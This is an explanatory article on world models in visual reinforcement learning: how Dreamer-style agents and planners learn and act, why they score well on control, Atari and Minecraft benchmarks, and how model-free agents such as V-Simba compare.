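# Generalisation and robustness of world models in visual reinforcement learning

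## What is a world model, and how does an agent act with one?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Given a summary of the current situation and a proposed action, it predicts the next situation and usually the reward. An agent can use the model to test actions without taking them in the environment, which is useful when every real trial uses simulator time or wears down a robot.

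*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a narrow and a broad use of the term "world model". In model-based reinforcement learning, it means a reward predictor together with a transition function, which assigns a probability to each possible next state given the current state and action. Elsewhere it covers general-purpose simulators, including large video generators. Agents that learn control from camera images mostly have world models in the narrow sense.

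### Reinforcement learning from images

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward through trial and error. For example, a simulated four-legged robot might have to learn to walk. At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation $x_t$, here a camera image of the robot. It then chooses an action $a_t$, here a set of commands to the joints, using a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent knows. The environment then produces a new image and a reward $r_t$, a number that is high when the robot moves forward at the right speed.

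The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards still to come:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its current policy.

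Images make the problem harder because one frame rarely shows everything that matters. A still picture of the robot shows where its legs are but not how fast they are moving, and the body may hide a leg. Murphy's example is a maze in which a picture of a door could come from many places, each calling for a different action. This setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a hidden state, and the agent receives only a partial and possibly noisy view of it. In principle, the agent should keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done so far. Computing that distribution exactly is intractable for any problem of realistic size, so agents for visual control instead learn a latent state, a vector of numbers that they update with every image and action.

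A model-free agent learns its policy or value function directly from its experience in the environment. A model-based agent also fits a world model to that experience and uses the model to improve its behaviour. In practice most such agents go round a loop: they act for a while, store what happened in a replay buffer, refit the model on the buffer, improve their behaviour with the model, and act again. Murphy writes the error that the model should minimise as

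$$\ell(\hat{M}, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(M_{\text{env}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat{M}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $M_{\text{env}}$ is the true environment, $\hat{M}$ the learned model, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The average runs over $\mu$, the states and actions that the agent's own policy visits. A model can therefore be badly wrong about situations outside $\mu$ and pay no penalty for it in training.

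The idea predates deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an added predictive module in 1990, and Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) learned behaviour from a model stored as a lookup table. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber applied the idea to images. They combined a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, with a recurrent network that predicted the next code. PlaNet (2019) introduced the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, and used it to search for actions. The first Dreamer (2020) kept the RSSM but trained a policy on its predictions. According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), DreamerV2 was the first agent of this kind to outperform humans in Atari games, and DreamerV3 was the first world-model design to work across many domains without specific tuning. *Training Agents Inside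 of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced the newest generation, Dreamer 4, which is built around a much larger model that learns from recorded video.

### Inside a Dreamer-style agent

DreamerV3 is a complete example. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) write its RSSM as six functions that share parameters $\phi$ and are trained together. The sign $\sim$ means "is sampled from", and a hat marks a prediction. The latent state $s_t$ consists of the vectors $h_t$ and $z_t$.

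| Part | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory from the previous latent state and action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Turns the current image into the random part of the latent state |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$ | Predicts that random part without the image |
| Reward predictor | $\hat{r}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{r}_t \mid s_t)$ | Predicts the reward |
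| Continue predictor | $\hat{c}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{c}_t \mid s_t)$ | Predicts whether the episode goes on (1) or ends (0) |
| Decoder | $\hat{x}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{x}_t \mid s_t)$ | Redraws the image |

The latent state has two parts. The vector $h_t$, the output of a recurrent network, is a deterministic memory that can hold information missing from a single frame, such as the speed of a leg. The vector $z_t$ holds the information that the newest image adds. In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, $z_t$ followed a Gaussian distribution. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, replaced the Gaussian with a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list, and DreamerV3 keeps that design.

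The encoder and the dynamics predictor both output a distribution over $z_t$, but only the encoder has access to the image. The agent uses the encoder while camera images keep arriving. To look ahead, it uses the predictor's sample $\hat{z}_t$ instead of the encoder's and feeds it to the sequence model with an action to get the next memory $h_{t+1}$. It then samples from the predictor again and can repeat this for any number of steps, producing a rollout without images.

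To sample all the categorical variables at once, which is faster, the dynamics predictor treats them as independent given $h_t$. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* lists this as a potential limitation, since the model does not capture the joint distribution of the next latent state. Suppose one variable encodes whether the robot's foot slipped and another whether its body tilted. If $h_t$ leaves the slip uncertain, the model can sample a slip without a tilt, a combination that never occurs.

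### The training loss

One loss trains all six parts on sequences from the replay buffer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\beta_{\text{pred}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta_{\text{dyn}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \beta_{\text{rep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the sequence, and the expectation is over latent states that the encoder samples. The weights $\beta$ are 1, 1 and 0.1. The middle weight was 0.5 in the first version of the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), and studies that built on that version also use 0.5.

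The prediction loss adds up three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(c_t \mid s_t)$$

Each term is large when the network assigned a low probability to what happened. The first is the reconstruction loss, effectively a squared error between the real image and the redrawn one. Its gradient flows back through the decoder into the encoder and the memory, which forces the latent state to keep whatever the decoder needs to redraw the scene, whether or not it is relevant to walking. The second term does the same for the reward. Rewards differ in scale between tasks, so DreamerV3 compresses them with the function $\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns a reward of 1,000 into about 6.9 and leaves small rewards almost unchanged.

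The other two losses tie the predicted latent state to the observed one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\ \|\ p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ \mathrm{sg}(p_\phi(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

For distributions over codes $k$, the divergence is $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_k q(k)\ln\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$. If the encoder, which receives the image, assigns 90% probability to one of two codes and the predictor assigns 50% to each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree.

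Both losses contain the same divergence but apply sg, the stop-gradient operator, to different parts of it. This operator treats its contents as a constant. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ holds the encoder's output constant and trains the predictor to match it, which is how the model learns the dynamics. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ holds the predictor's output constant and trains the encoder to match it, which makes the latent state easier to predict. Because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ has a tenth of the weight, the two losses mostly train the predictor and adjust the encoder only slightly.

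If trained on the KL terms alone, the encoder could minimise both by outputting the same code for every image. The reconstruction loss counteracts this, and so does the $\max(1, \cdot)$, known as free bits. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, the KL terms stop contributing gradients and training concentrates on the prediction loss. Hafner and colleagues write that earlier world models needed the pressure towards predictable latents to be tuned by hand for each domain. It had to be strong for visually complex scenes, which contain detail that control does not need, and weak for simple games in which a few pixels decide the outcome. Free bits and the small weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ together let DreamerV3 use one setting for both.

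### One image of a walking robot

Dreamer's image network takes images of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, so one frame of the four-legged robot enters the model as 12,288 numbers. Convolutional layers, each halving the height and width, reduce the frame to a 4 × 4 grid of features. The encoder flattens this grid, combines it with the memory $h_t$, and outputs probabilities for 32 categorical variables. In the default 200-million-parameter model, each variable has 64 possible codes. Sampling one code per variable gives $z_t$, a vector of 2,048 numbers, of which 32 are ones and the rest are zeros. The memory $h_t$ adds 8,192 numbers.

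The latent state of the large model therefore contains nearly as many numbers as the image. The compression happens in $z_t$, which consists of 32 choices among 64 codes and so carries at most 192 bits, compared with 98,304 bits for an uncompressed frame at eight bits per number. A new image can enter the memory only through $z_t$, so everything else the agent knows about the robot has to come from earlier frames.

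Some DreamerV3 models have different sizes, which matters when comparing experiments. The revised text of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that a 12-million-parameter model performs equally well on the control suites, and uses that model for them. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), a study of generalisation to changed physics, uses the "small" variant of the first version.

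| | Small variant in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* | 12 million parameters | 200 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory $h_t$ | 512 | 1,024* | 8,192 |
| Variables × codes in $z_t$ | 32 × 32 | 32 × 16 | 32 × 64 |
| Most information $z_t$ can carry | 160 bits | 128 bits | 192 bits |

\* The preprint lists 1,024, but its own sizing rule, eight times the hidden size of 256, gives 2,048.

The decoder redraws the robot from the latent state of this one frame, and the reward predictor uses the same state to estimate how well the robot is walking. The model can also predict future frames. Hafner and colleagues gave it five frames of a robot video that it had not trained on, plus the full sequence of actions. It then predicted the next 45 frames without seeing another image. The predicted frames are a rough check on what the model has learned about the robot's movement, though the test video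 shows the same kind of robot in the same kind of scene as the training data.

### Learning behaviour in imagination

Dreamer learns its behaviour with two further networks, an actor and a critic, which take the latent state $s_t$ as input rather than the decoder's images. The actor is the policy, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, with parameters $\theta$. The critic is the value function and estimates the return from each latent state. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that policy optimisation can use latent trajectories throughout, without images, because the model predicts its dynamics in latent space.

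Imagination training starts from real experience. DreamerV3 draws 16 sequences of 64 steps from the replay buffer and encodes them into 1,024 latent states. Each imagined rollout starts from one of these states and runs for 15 steps. At each step, the actor samples an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor samples the next $\hat{z}$, and the reward and continue predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues. If all 1,024 states serve as starting points, one batch produces 15,360 imagined steps.

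Fifteen steps are far too few to judge a way of walking. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, rewards matter over a span of roughly 333 steps. The critic covers the remainder. In the notation of the 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues combine predicted rewards and critic estimates in the $\lambda$-return:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\Big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\Big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v(s_T)$$

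where $v$ is the critic's estimate and $T$ now marks the last imagined state. The formula is a weighted average of many estimates. One trusts a single predicted reward and then the critic, the next trusts two predicted rewards and then the critic, and so on to the end of the rollout. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimate that uses all the predicted rewards receives a little under half of the weight. The continue flag $c_t$ cuts the sum off where the model expects the episode to end.

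The critic learns to predict these $\lambda$-returns. The actor learns to make an action more probable when its $\lambda$-return is above the critic's estimate and less probable when the return is below it. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. Neither network passes gradients back into the world model, so their training objectives do not shape the latent state.

Murphy calls this approach background planning. Dyna also uses it, but trains its policy on both real and imagined data, whereas Dreamer's actor learns from imagined data alone. The 2025 version of DreamerV3 also trains the critic on some real data, at a weight of 0.3. If the model predicts a high reward where the environment would give none, the actor cannot detect the error directly. The agent corrects the error later by acting in the environment, collecting evidence of the mistake, and refitting the model.

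After training, the actor chooses actions without lookahead. Each new image passes through the encoder into the latent state, and the actor uses that state to output an action. The dynamics predictor, reward predictor and decoder are not used to choose it. A trained Dreamer agent therefore depends on its world model only to infer the current latent state, and a changed image can harm the agent only by changing that state. Errors in the model's predictions do their harm during training, when the actor learns from those predictions.

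### Planning at decision time

The alternative is to search the model for good actions at every step. In model predictive control, or MPC, the agent encodes the current image, looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome over a limited number of steps, carries out the first action or first few actions, and then searches again from the new image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, an open-source platform for training and testing world models, state the problem as a minimisation:

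$$\min \sum_t c(s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the dynamics model and $c$ is a cost. The cost may be the negative of the predicted reward, or the distance between the latent state and that of a goal image. In the second case, the user can set a new goal by supplying a new image, with no further training.

A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method, which PlaNet uses. It draws many candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, and the world model rolls out and scores each one. The method then refits the Gaussian to the best few candidates, draws again, and repeats until the scores are good enough. A similar method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), saves computation by starting each search from the previous solution, shifted forward by one step. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, adds candidates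 from a learned policy to MPPI's random samples. If the model is differentiable, a planner can also improve the actions by following the gradient of the score.

MPC chooses the whole sequence of actions before the agent observes the outcome of the first, which can lead to a poor first move when outcomes are random. Murphy gives an example with two possible first moves. Going down guarantees a reward of 20. Going up leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one place, going up again earns 30 and going down earns nothing; in the other, these rewards are swapped. Any fixed plan that begins with "up" earns 15 on average, so the planner goes down. An agent that took into account that it would see where it was before choosing its second move would go up and earn 30 every time. Replanning at each step reduces the harm but cannot undo a poor first move.

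Search also takes time at every step, while Dreamer's actor needs one pass through a network. The larger difference for robustness is that a planner relies on the dynamics model's forecasts each time it acts, whereas Dreamer's actor learns from them during training. If the robot becomes heavier after training, the planner immediately chooses actions based on wrong forecasts, while the actor follows a policy it learned from forecasts that used to be right. Correcting the model improves the planner's actions at once, but the actor has to train again.

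### What the latent state learns to predict

World models also differ in the targets used to train their latent state, and so in what that state can leave out. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation, names DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 as the two leading approaches, and they use different kinds of target.

| Model | What training asks the latent state to predict | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
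| PlaNet | Images, rewards | Planning (cross-entropy method) |
| DreamerV1–V3 | Images, rewards | Policy from imagination training |
| TD-MPC2 | Rewards, values, next latent state | Planning (MPPI) with help from a learned policy |
| DINO-WM | Next features from a frozen, pretrained encoder | Planning towards a goal image |
| PLDM | Next latent state, encoder learned jointly | Planning towards a goal image |
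| LeWorldModel | Next latent state, encoder learned jointly | Planning towards a goal image |

PlaNet and the first three generations of Dreamer predict pixels. The image supplies a rich training signal at every step, even when the agent earns no reward. Hafner and colleagues blocked the gradients from reconstruction in DreamerV3 and, separately, those from reward and value prediction, and found that performance depends mostly on reconstruction. But predicting pixels also forces the latent state to describe the floor, the sky and anything else in view.

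TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Its latent state has to support predictions of reward and value, and can discard information that affects neither. Murphy relates this to value equivalence, under which a representation may treat two situations as one if they have the same value. Rewards alone can provide little training signal, though, particularly in tasks that give a reward only at the end. TD-MPC2 therefore also trains the dynamics model to predict the next latent state.

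The remaining models follow the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and make the prediction of future representations their main task. With an encoder $E_\phi$ and a dynamics model $M_\theta$, a typical loss is

$$\big\|\,M_\theta(E_\phi(x_t), a_t) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar{\phi}}(x_{t+1})\big)\big\|^2$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is a slowly moving average of the encoder's parameters. No term refers to pixels or rewards, so the loss has a useless perfect solution: an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes the next vector trivial to predict. Researchers call this representational collapse. The slow-moving target is one defence against it, and an added term that rewards varied, informative latent states is another.

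Maes and colleagues summarise how three recent models handle collapse. PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model) learns its encoder and dynamics together from recorded trajectories, with extra regularisation terms to keep training stable. LeWorldModel simplifies that objective, still trains stably, and is the fastest latent world model on their platform. DINO-WM avoids collapse altogether by freezing its encoder, DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of general images. It trains only a predictor of how the features of each image patch will change. Its latent state therefore contains whatever DINOv2 extracts from an image, whether or not the task needs it, and training on more data from the robot does not change what DINOv2 extracts.

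## Why do world models score so well on visual control benchmarks?

Researchers test DreamerV3 and competing methods mainly on controlling simulated robots, playing Atari games and finding diamonds in Minecraft. These tasks differ in how much experience the agent may collect and how often it earns a reward, so a high score can have a different cause in each.

### The tasks and their budgets

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of control tasks for simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a four-legged robot. In its visual version, the agent receives only camera images. Hafner and colleagues use 20 of the tasks and allow 1 million environment steps for each. Every action lasts two steps, so the agent makes 500,000 decisions per task. An episode runs for 1,000 steps, and a perfect return is close to 1,000. Some tasks give a reward at almost every step, while others, such as the sparse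 version of swinging up a pole, give one only near the goal.

Atari 100k consists of 26 games, with 100,000 decisions in each. Every action repeats for four frames, which makes 400,000 frames or about two hours of play. Raw scores differ in scale between games, so papers convert them to a human-normalised score. *JEDI* (2026), a paper on a world model that uses diffusion, writes it as

$$\mathrm{HNS} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

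Human-normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* lists the usual reference values, which come from earlier tests of professional players. In Pong, the raw scores are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. DreamerV3's raw score of −4 converts to 47%.

In the Minecraft diamond task, each episode starts in a new, randomly generated world. The agent begins with nothing and has to reach 12 milestones, from collecting a log through making wooden, stone and iron pickaxes to mining a diamond. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each milestone in an episode, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health it regains or loses. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes of play. Training is limited to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

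Hafner and colleagues simplified the controls in DreamerV3's version of Minecraft. The agent picks one of 25 actions, including ready-made crafting commands, and blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, a player holds down the mouse button for hundreds of steps to break a block, which an untrained policy would do by chance about once in $10^{560}$ attempts. The agent also receives its health and inventory as numbers, so the task is not purely visual.

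### DreamerV3's scores

The DreamerV3 preprint reports these results, as well as results on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles.

| Benchmark | Budget in environment steps | DreamerV3 | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite from images, 20 tasks (mean return) | 1 million | 786 | DrQ-v2 705, CURL 525, PPO 206 |
| Atari 100k, 26 games (mean / median HNS) | 400,000 | 125% / 49% | IRIS 105% / 29%, TWM 96% / 51%, SPR 62% / 40%, PPO 11% / 2% |
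| Atari, 57 games (median HNS) | 200 million | 830% | MuZero 693%, PPO 180% |
| ProcGen, 16 games (normalised mean) | 50 million | 66.0 | PPG 64.9, PPO 42.8 |
| DMLab, 30 tasks (mean HNS, capped at 100% per task) | 100 million | 71.4% | IMPALA 66.3% with 1 billion steps, PPO 35.9% |
| Minecraft diamond (return) | 100 million | 9.1 | IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3, PPO 5.1 |

IRIS, TWM and MuZero are model-based and the other rivals are model-free. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a widely used general-purpose method, and here it ran with one fixed setting throughout, as DreamerV3 did. DrQ-v2 is a specialist in visual control that trains on randomly shifted copies of each image. (The preprint's table for visual control has its mean and median labels the wrong way round. The means above follow from the scores it lists for each task.)

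The journal version adds TD-MPC2 as a baseline. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outperforms it from images but only matches it when both agents receive the robot's joint positions and speeds directly. They also found that TD-MPC2's code shifts and stacks its input images, which its paper does not document, and that its performance from images depends heavily on this step.

A few tasks account for much of some averages. On the Control Suite, DreamerV3 scores higher than DrQ-v2 on 13 tasks, lower on six and the same on one. Two tasks in which a robot finger turns an object account for more than 60% of the total gap. Without them, the mean lead shrinks from 81 points to 34. On Atari 100k, DreamerV3 has a human-normalised mean of 125% but beats the human reference in only seven of the 26 games, and Boxing and Krull contribute about 40% of the mean. In Freeway, the player has to cross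 a busy road, and an agent that never gets across has no reward for its model to learn from. DreamerV3 scores 0 in this game, the same as a random policy.

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all ten training runs, while PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA found none. In the video that Hafner and colleagues published, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Expert human players need 20 to 30 minutes to find one, according to Scientific American (2025). Even by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

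DreamerV3 was still a standard baseline in 2026. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 110.4% on Atari 100k for one model that plays all 26 games, and 114.2% for its own rerun of STORM, an earlier world-model agent. Both are below DreamerV3's 125%, though the single model needs half the storage STORM does for the 26 games. EfficientZero, which uses its model to search ahead at every move, reached 190% in 2021 under easier conditions, including higher-resolution images and early resets of the game.

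*NASDAQ* (2026) adds a dynamics objective to a form of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. It outscores DreamerV3 in Asterix (1,320 to 1,062) and Breakout (17 to 10) but scores lower in Battle Zone (4,880 to 20,300) and Bank Heist (35 to 398). Training on the particular game still matters more than general ability. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained on one game each with a variant of PPO beat current vision-language models on 14 of 16 games.

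### Learning from the image

One explanation is that images give the model far more to learn from than rewards do. Each frame has 12,288 numbers to reconstruct, while the reward is a single number that is often zero.

Hafner and colleagues' gradient-blocking experiment, run on 14 tasks, showed that DreamerV3 relies mostly on reconstruction. In one version, they stopped the gradients from reward and value prediction at the latent state. (The actor and critic generally don't train the world model, but the value gradients are an exception.) The predictors still learned, but the encoder and memory no longer adjusted to help them. In the other version, they stopped the reconstruction gradients at the same point. The decoder still learned to reconstruct images from whatever the latent state contained, but the encoder was no longer trained to keep the information the decoder needed.

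According to the preprint, the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. DreamerV3 is unusual in relying on reconstruction, since most earlier agents learned their representations from rewards and values alone.

The experiment supports the dense-signal explanation for DreamerV3, but it does not establish that pixels are the best thing to predict. None of the versions replaced reconstruction with another dense target, such as the next latent state, and TD-MPC2 scores well without a decoder. The ablation also does not measure the value of imagination training, because all three versions learned their policies that way. The finding concerns how the agent learns visual representations, so a model-free agent could in principle get the same benefit by adding a prediction task to its encoder, and several now do.

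### More training for each real step

Dreamer also trains more per real decision in visual control than in Atari 100k or Minecraft. In the preprint, the replay ratio, which is the number of stored time steps the agent trains on for each new one it collects, is 512 for visual control, 128 for Atari 100k and 32 for Minecraft. If every replayed state starts a 15-step rollout, the actor trains on 7,680 imagined steps for each real decision in the Control Suite, 1,920 in Atari 100k and 480 in Minecraft.

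Hafner and colleagues varied the replay ratio on Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game, and on one DMLab task. Higher ratios gave higher scores and reduced the amount of real experience the agent needed. But a higher ratio means more updates for both the world model and the policy, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain comes from better predictions or from more policy training.

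Model-free agents can also reuse old data. V-Simba, a model-free agent from 2026, trains on 256 stored transitions for each real decision, compared with 512 for DreamerV3 in the same suite. The larger difference is that V-Simba learns from the action the agent took in a stored state, while Dreamer's actor can try its current preferred action from that state, follow the predicted consequences, and try a different action the next time the state comes up. This advantage lasts only while the predictions are accurate, which is easiest to achieve when the agent keeps collecting data in the same environment.

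### Settings that transfer, and larger models

Many reinforcement learning methods need new settings for each domain because rewards differ in size and frequency. DreamerV3's normalisation methods address this directly. When the actor learns, the agent scales the advantage of an action, meaning its estimated return minus the critic's estimate for that state:

$$\frac{R^\lambda_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}$$

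Here $S$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. The advantage is divided by $S$, or by 1 if $S$ is smaller than 1. If returns vary over a range of 2,000, an advantage of 100 becomes 0.05, but if they vary over a range of 0.01, the advantage is unchanged. This lower limit stops random noise in tasks with hardly any reward from being amplified until it outweighs the exploration bonus, so one fixed bonus works on every task.

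The reward predictor and critic also output probabilities over bins whose spacing grows exponentially, rather than predicting a large number directly. For a value of 12 between bins at 10 and 20, the training target is 80% on the lower bin and 20% on the upper one. The size of the gradient depends on these probabilities, so a reward of 10,000 does not produce a gradient thousands of times larger than a reward of 1.

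Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on the same 14 tasks, and average performance fell each time. The two-part KL loss with free bits mattered most, followed by return scaling and the bins. Each technique could be essential on some tasks and make no difference on others, as one would expect of methods meant to let a single setting cover very different tasks. But return scaling and the bins are unrelated to predicting the future, and a model-free agent can use them too. Part of DreamerV3's lead over older model-free agents may therefore come from more stable training.

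Model size explains less of the high scores. On Crafter and the DMLab task, scores rose steadily across six models from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and the larger models also needed less experience. But the smallest of the six is enough for the Control Suite, so the high scores there don't depend on a very large network.

### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4's Minecraft agent entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors. The agent doesn't enter the game until its final test, so it cannot correct its world model by acting during training. It sees the full-resolution image and uses a mouse and keyboard, without an inventory readout, crafting commands or faster block-breaking.

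The world model has 2 billion parameters in two transformers, networks that relate many pieces of input to one another. The first, the tokenizer, compresses video frames. It learns by reconstructing frames after losing up to 90% of the image patches. The second predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions. During training it receives a mixture of the true representation $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$,

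$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1,$$

and learns to recover $x_1$. Generating a frame means starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in stages. Ordinary diffusion models may need 64 stages. Dreamer 4 also learns to take one large step that lands where two smaller ones would have, and needs only four. It runs at 21 frames a second on a single graphics processor, with a memory of 9.6 seconds.

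Training has three phases. The model first learns to predict video. It then learns to predict rewards and to imitate the contractors' actions (behavioural cloning). Finally, imagination training improves the policy while the transformer stays fixed. A penalty keeps the policy close to the cloned one, which discourages it from entering situations the recordings do not cover.

Each agent in the table below played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes in random worlds. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that learned to play by imitating 270,000 hours of YouTube gameplay. Gemma 3 is a pretrained vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned to imitate the contractors.

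| Share of episodes reaching the item | VPT, fine-tuned | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The diamond rate is seven episodes in 1,000, so the iron pickaxe gives a more reliable comparison. Starting from the world model's representation instead of from scratch raised the success rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagination training raised it further to 29.0%. The representation therefore contributed slightly more than imagination training. This agrees with the DreamerV3 ablation, although the world model trained on all the recordings and the from-scratch policy trained only on the relevant parts of them. Imagination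 training also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

The comparison with VPT is less even. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of the data, but during the test it also receives a sequence of instructions, from mining logs and crafting planks up to obtaining the diamond, while VPT receives none. Without these instructions, the success rate of the policy cloned from the world model fell from 89.4% to 38.4% for the stone pickaxe and from 16.9% to 0.1% for the iron pickaxe. That still beats VPT on the stone pickaxe, but much of the gap at the later milestones comes from telling the agent what to do next. A separate version of VPT did obtain diamonds, after 194,000 hours of practice in the game.

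The researchers also asked a person to play inside the model and attempt 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in structures the player had never built. The result suggests that Dreamer 4 predicts the effects of actions well enough for a person to use it, not just its own policy. The tasks and the training recordings both came from ordinary Minecraft.

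### Can model-free agents catch up?

If much of Dreamer's advantage comes from stable training, a model-free agent with a better network should be able to close the gap. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this. It keeps soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, with randomly shifted images, and mainly changes the network and how it learns values. The resulting agent uses no dynamics model, planning or imagined data.

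V-Simba is designed to fix problems in DrQ-v2's network, which many visual agents reuse. As that network learned to make a simulated dog stand, many of its units became nearly inactive, it produced similar features for different images, and its weights and gradients grew very large. V-Simba adds layers that rescale the features at many points in the network, penalises large weights, and uses shortcut connections between layers. Its critic predicts probabilities over bins, as DreamerV3's does, and it scales rewards by the spread of recent returns. To reduce computation, it shrinks the image early. V-Simba has 5.0 million parameters, compared with DrQ-v2's 7.2 million, and trains for 1 million steps in 4.8 hours instead of 5.4.

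Kim and colleagues tested V-Simba, an agent without a world model, on 29 tasks, with the same settings and 1 million steps per task. On 11 Control Suite tasks of medium difficulty, V-Simba surpasses TD-MPC2 and is competitive with MR.Q, the leading agent in their comparison. World models previously had a clear lead on these tasks. In the DreamerV3 preprint, DreamerV3 averages 705 on them and DrQ-v2 averages 543. On seven harder tasks with dog and humanoid bodies, V-Simba again performs about as well as MR.Q, though neither fully solves them. V-Simba also solves or nearly solves three robot-hand tasks that give a reward only on success, where an agent without a world model might be expected to struggle most.

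Removing single parts from V-Simba lowered its average score over all 29 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full V-Simba | 0.549 ± 0.060 |
| Without reward scaling | 0.519 ± 0.080 |
| Without bins in the critic | 0.504 ± 0.079 |
| Without weight penalty | 0.492 ± 0.080 |
| Without normalisation layers | 0.492 ± 0.081 |

The error ranges overlap and each version ran only three times, so the order of importance is uncertain. However, every removal changed the results in the same direction, and two of the removed components, reward scaling and bins, have close counterparts in DreamerV3.

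This is good evidence that an agent does not need a world model to do well on visual control, but weaker evidence that V-Simba beats every world-model agent. The paper's text reports that V-Simba overtakes TD-MPC2 but does not claim a lead over DreamerV3. V-Simba's advantage in computing time also depends on which agent it is compared with. In the tests by Hafner and colleagues, TD-MPC2 took 8.0 days to train from images, while the small DreamerV3 took about a tenth of a day, on a faster graphics processor than V-Simba used.

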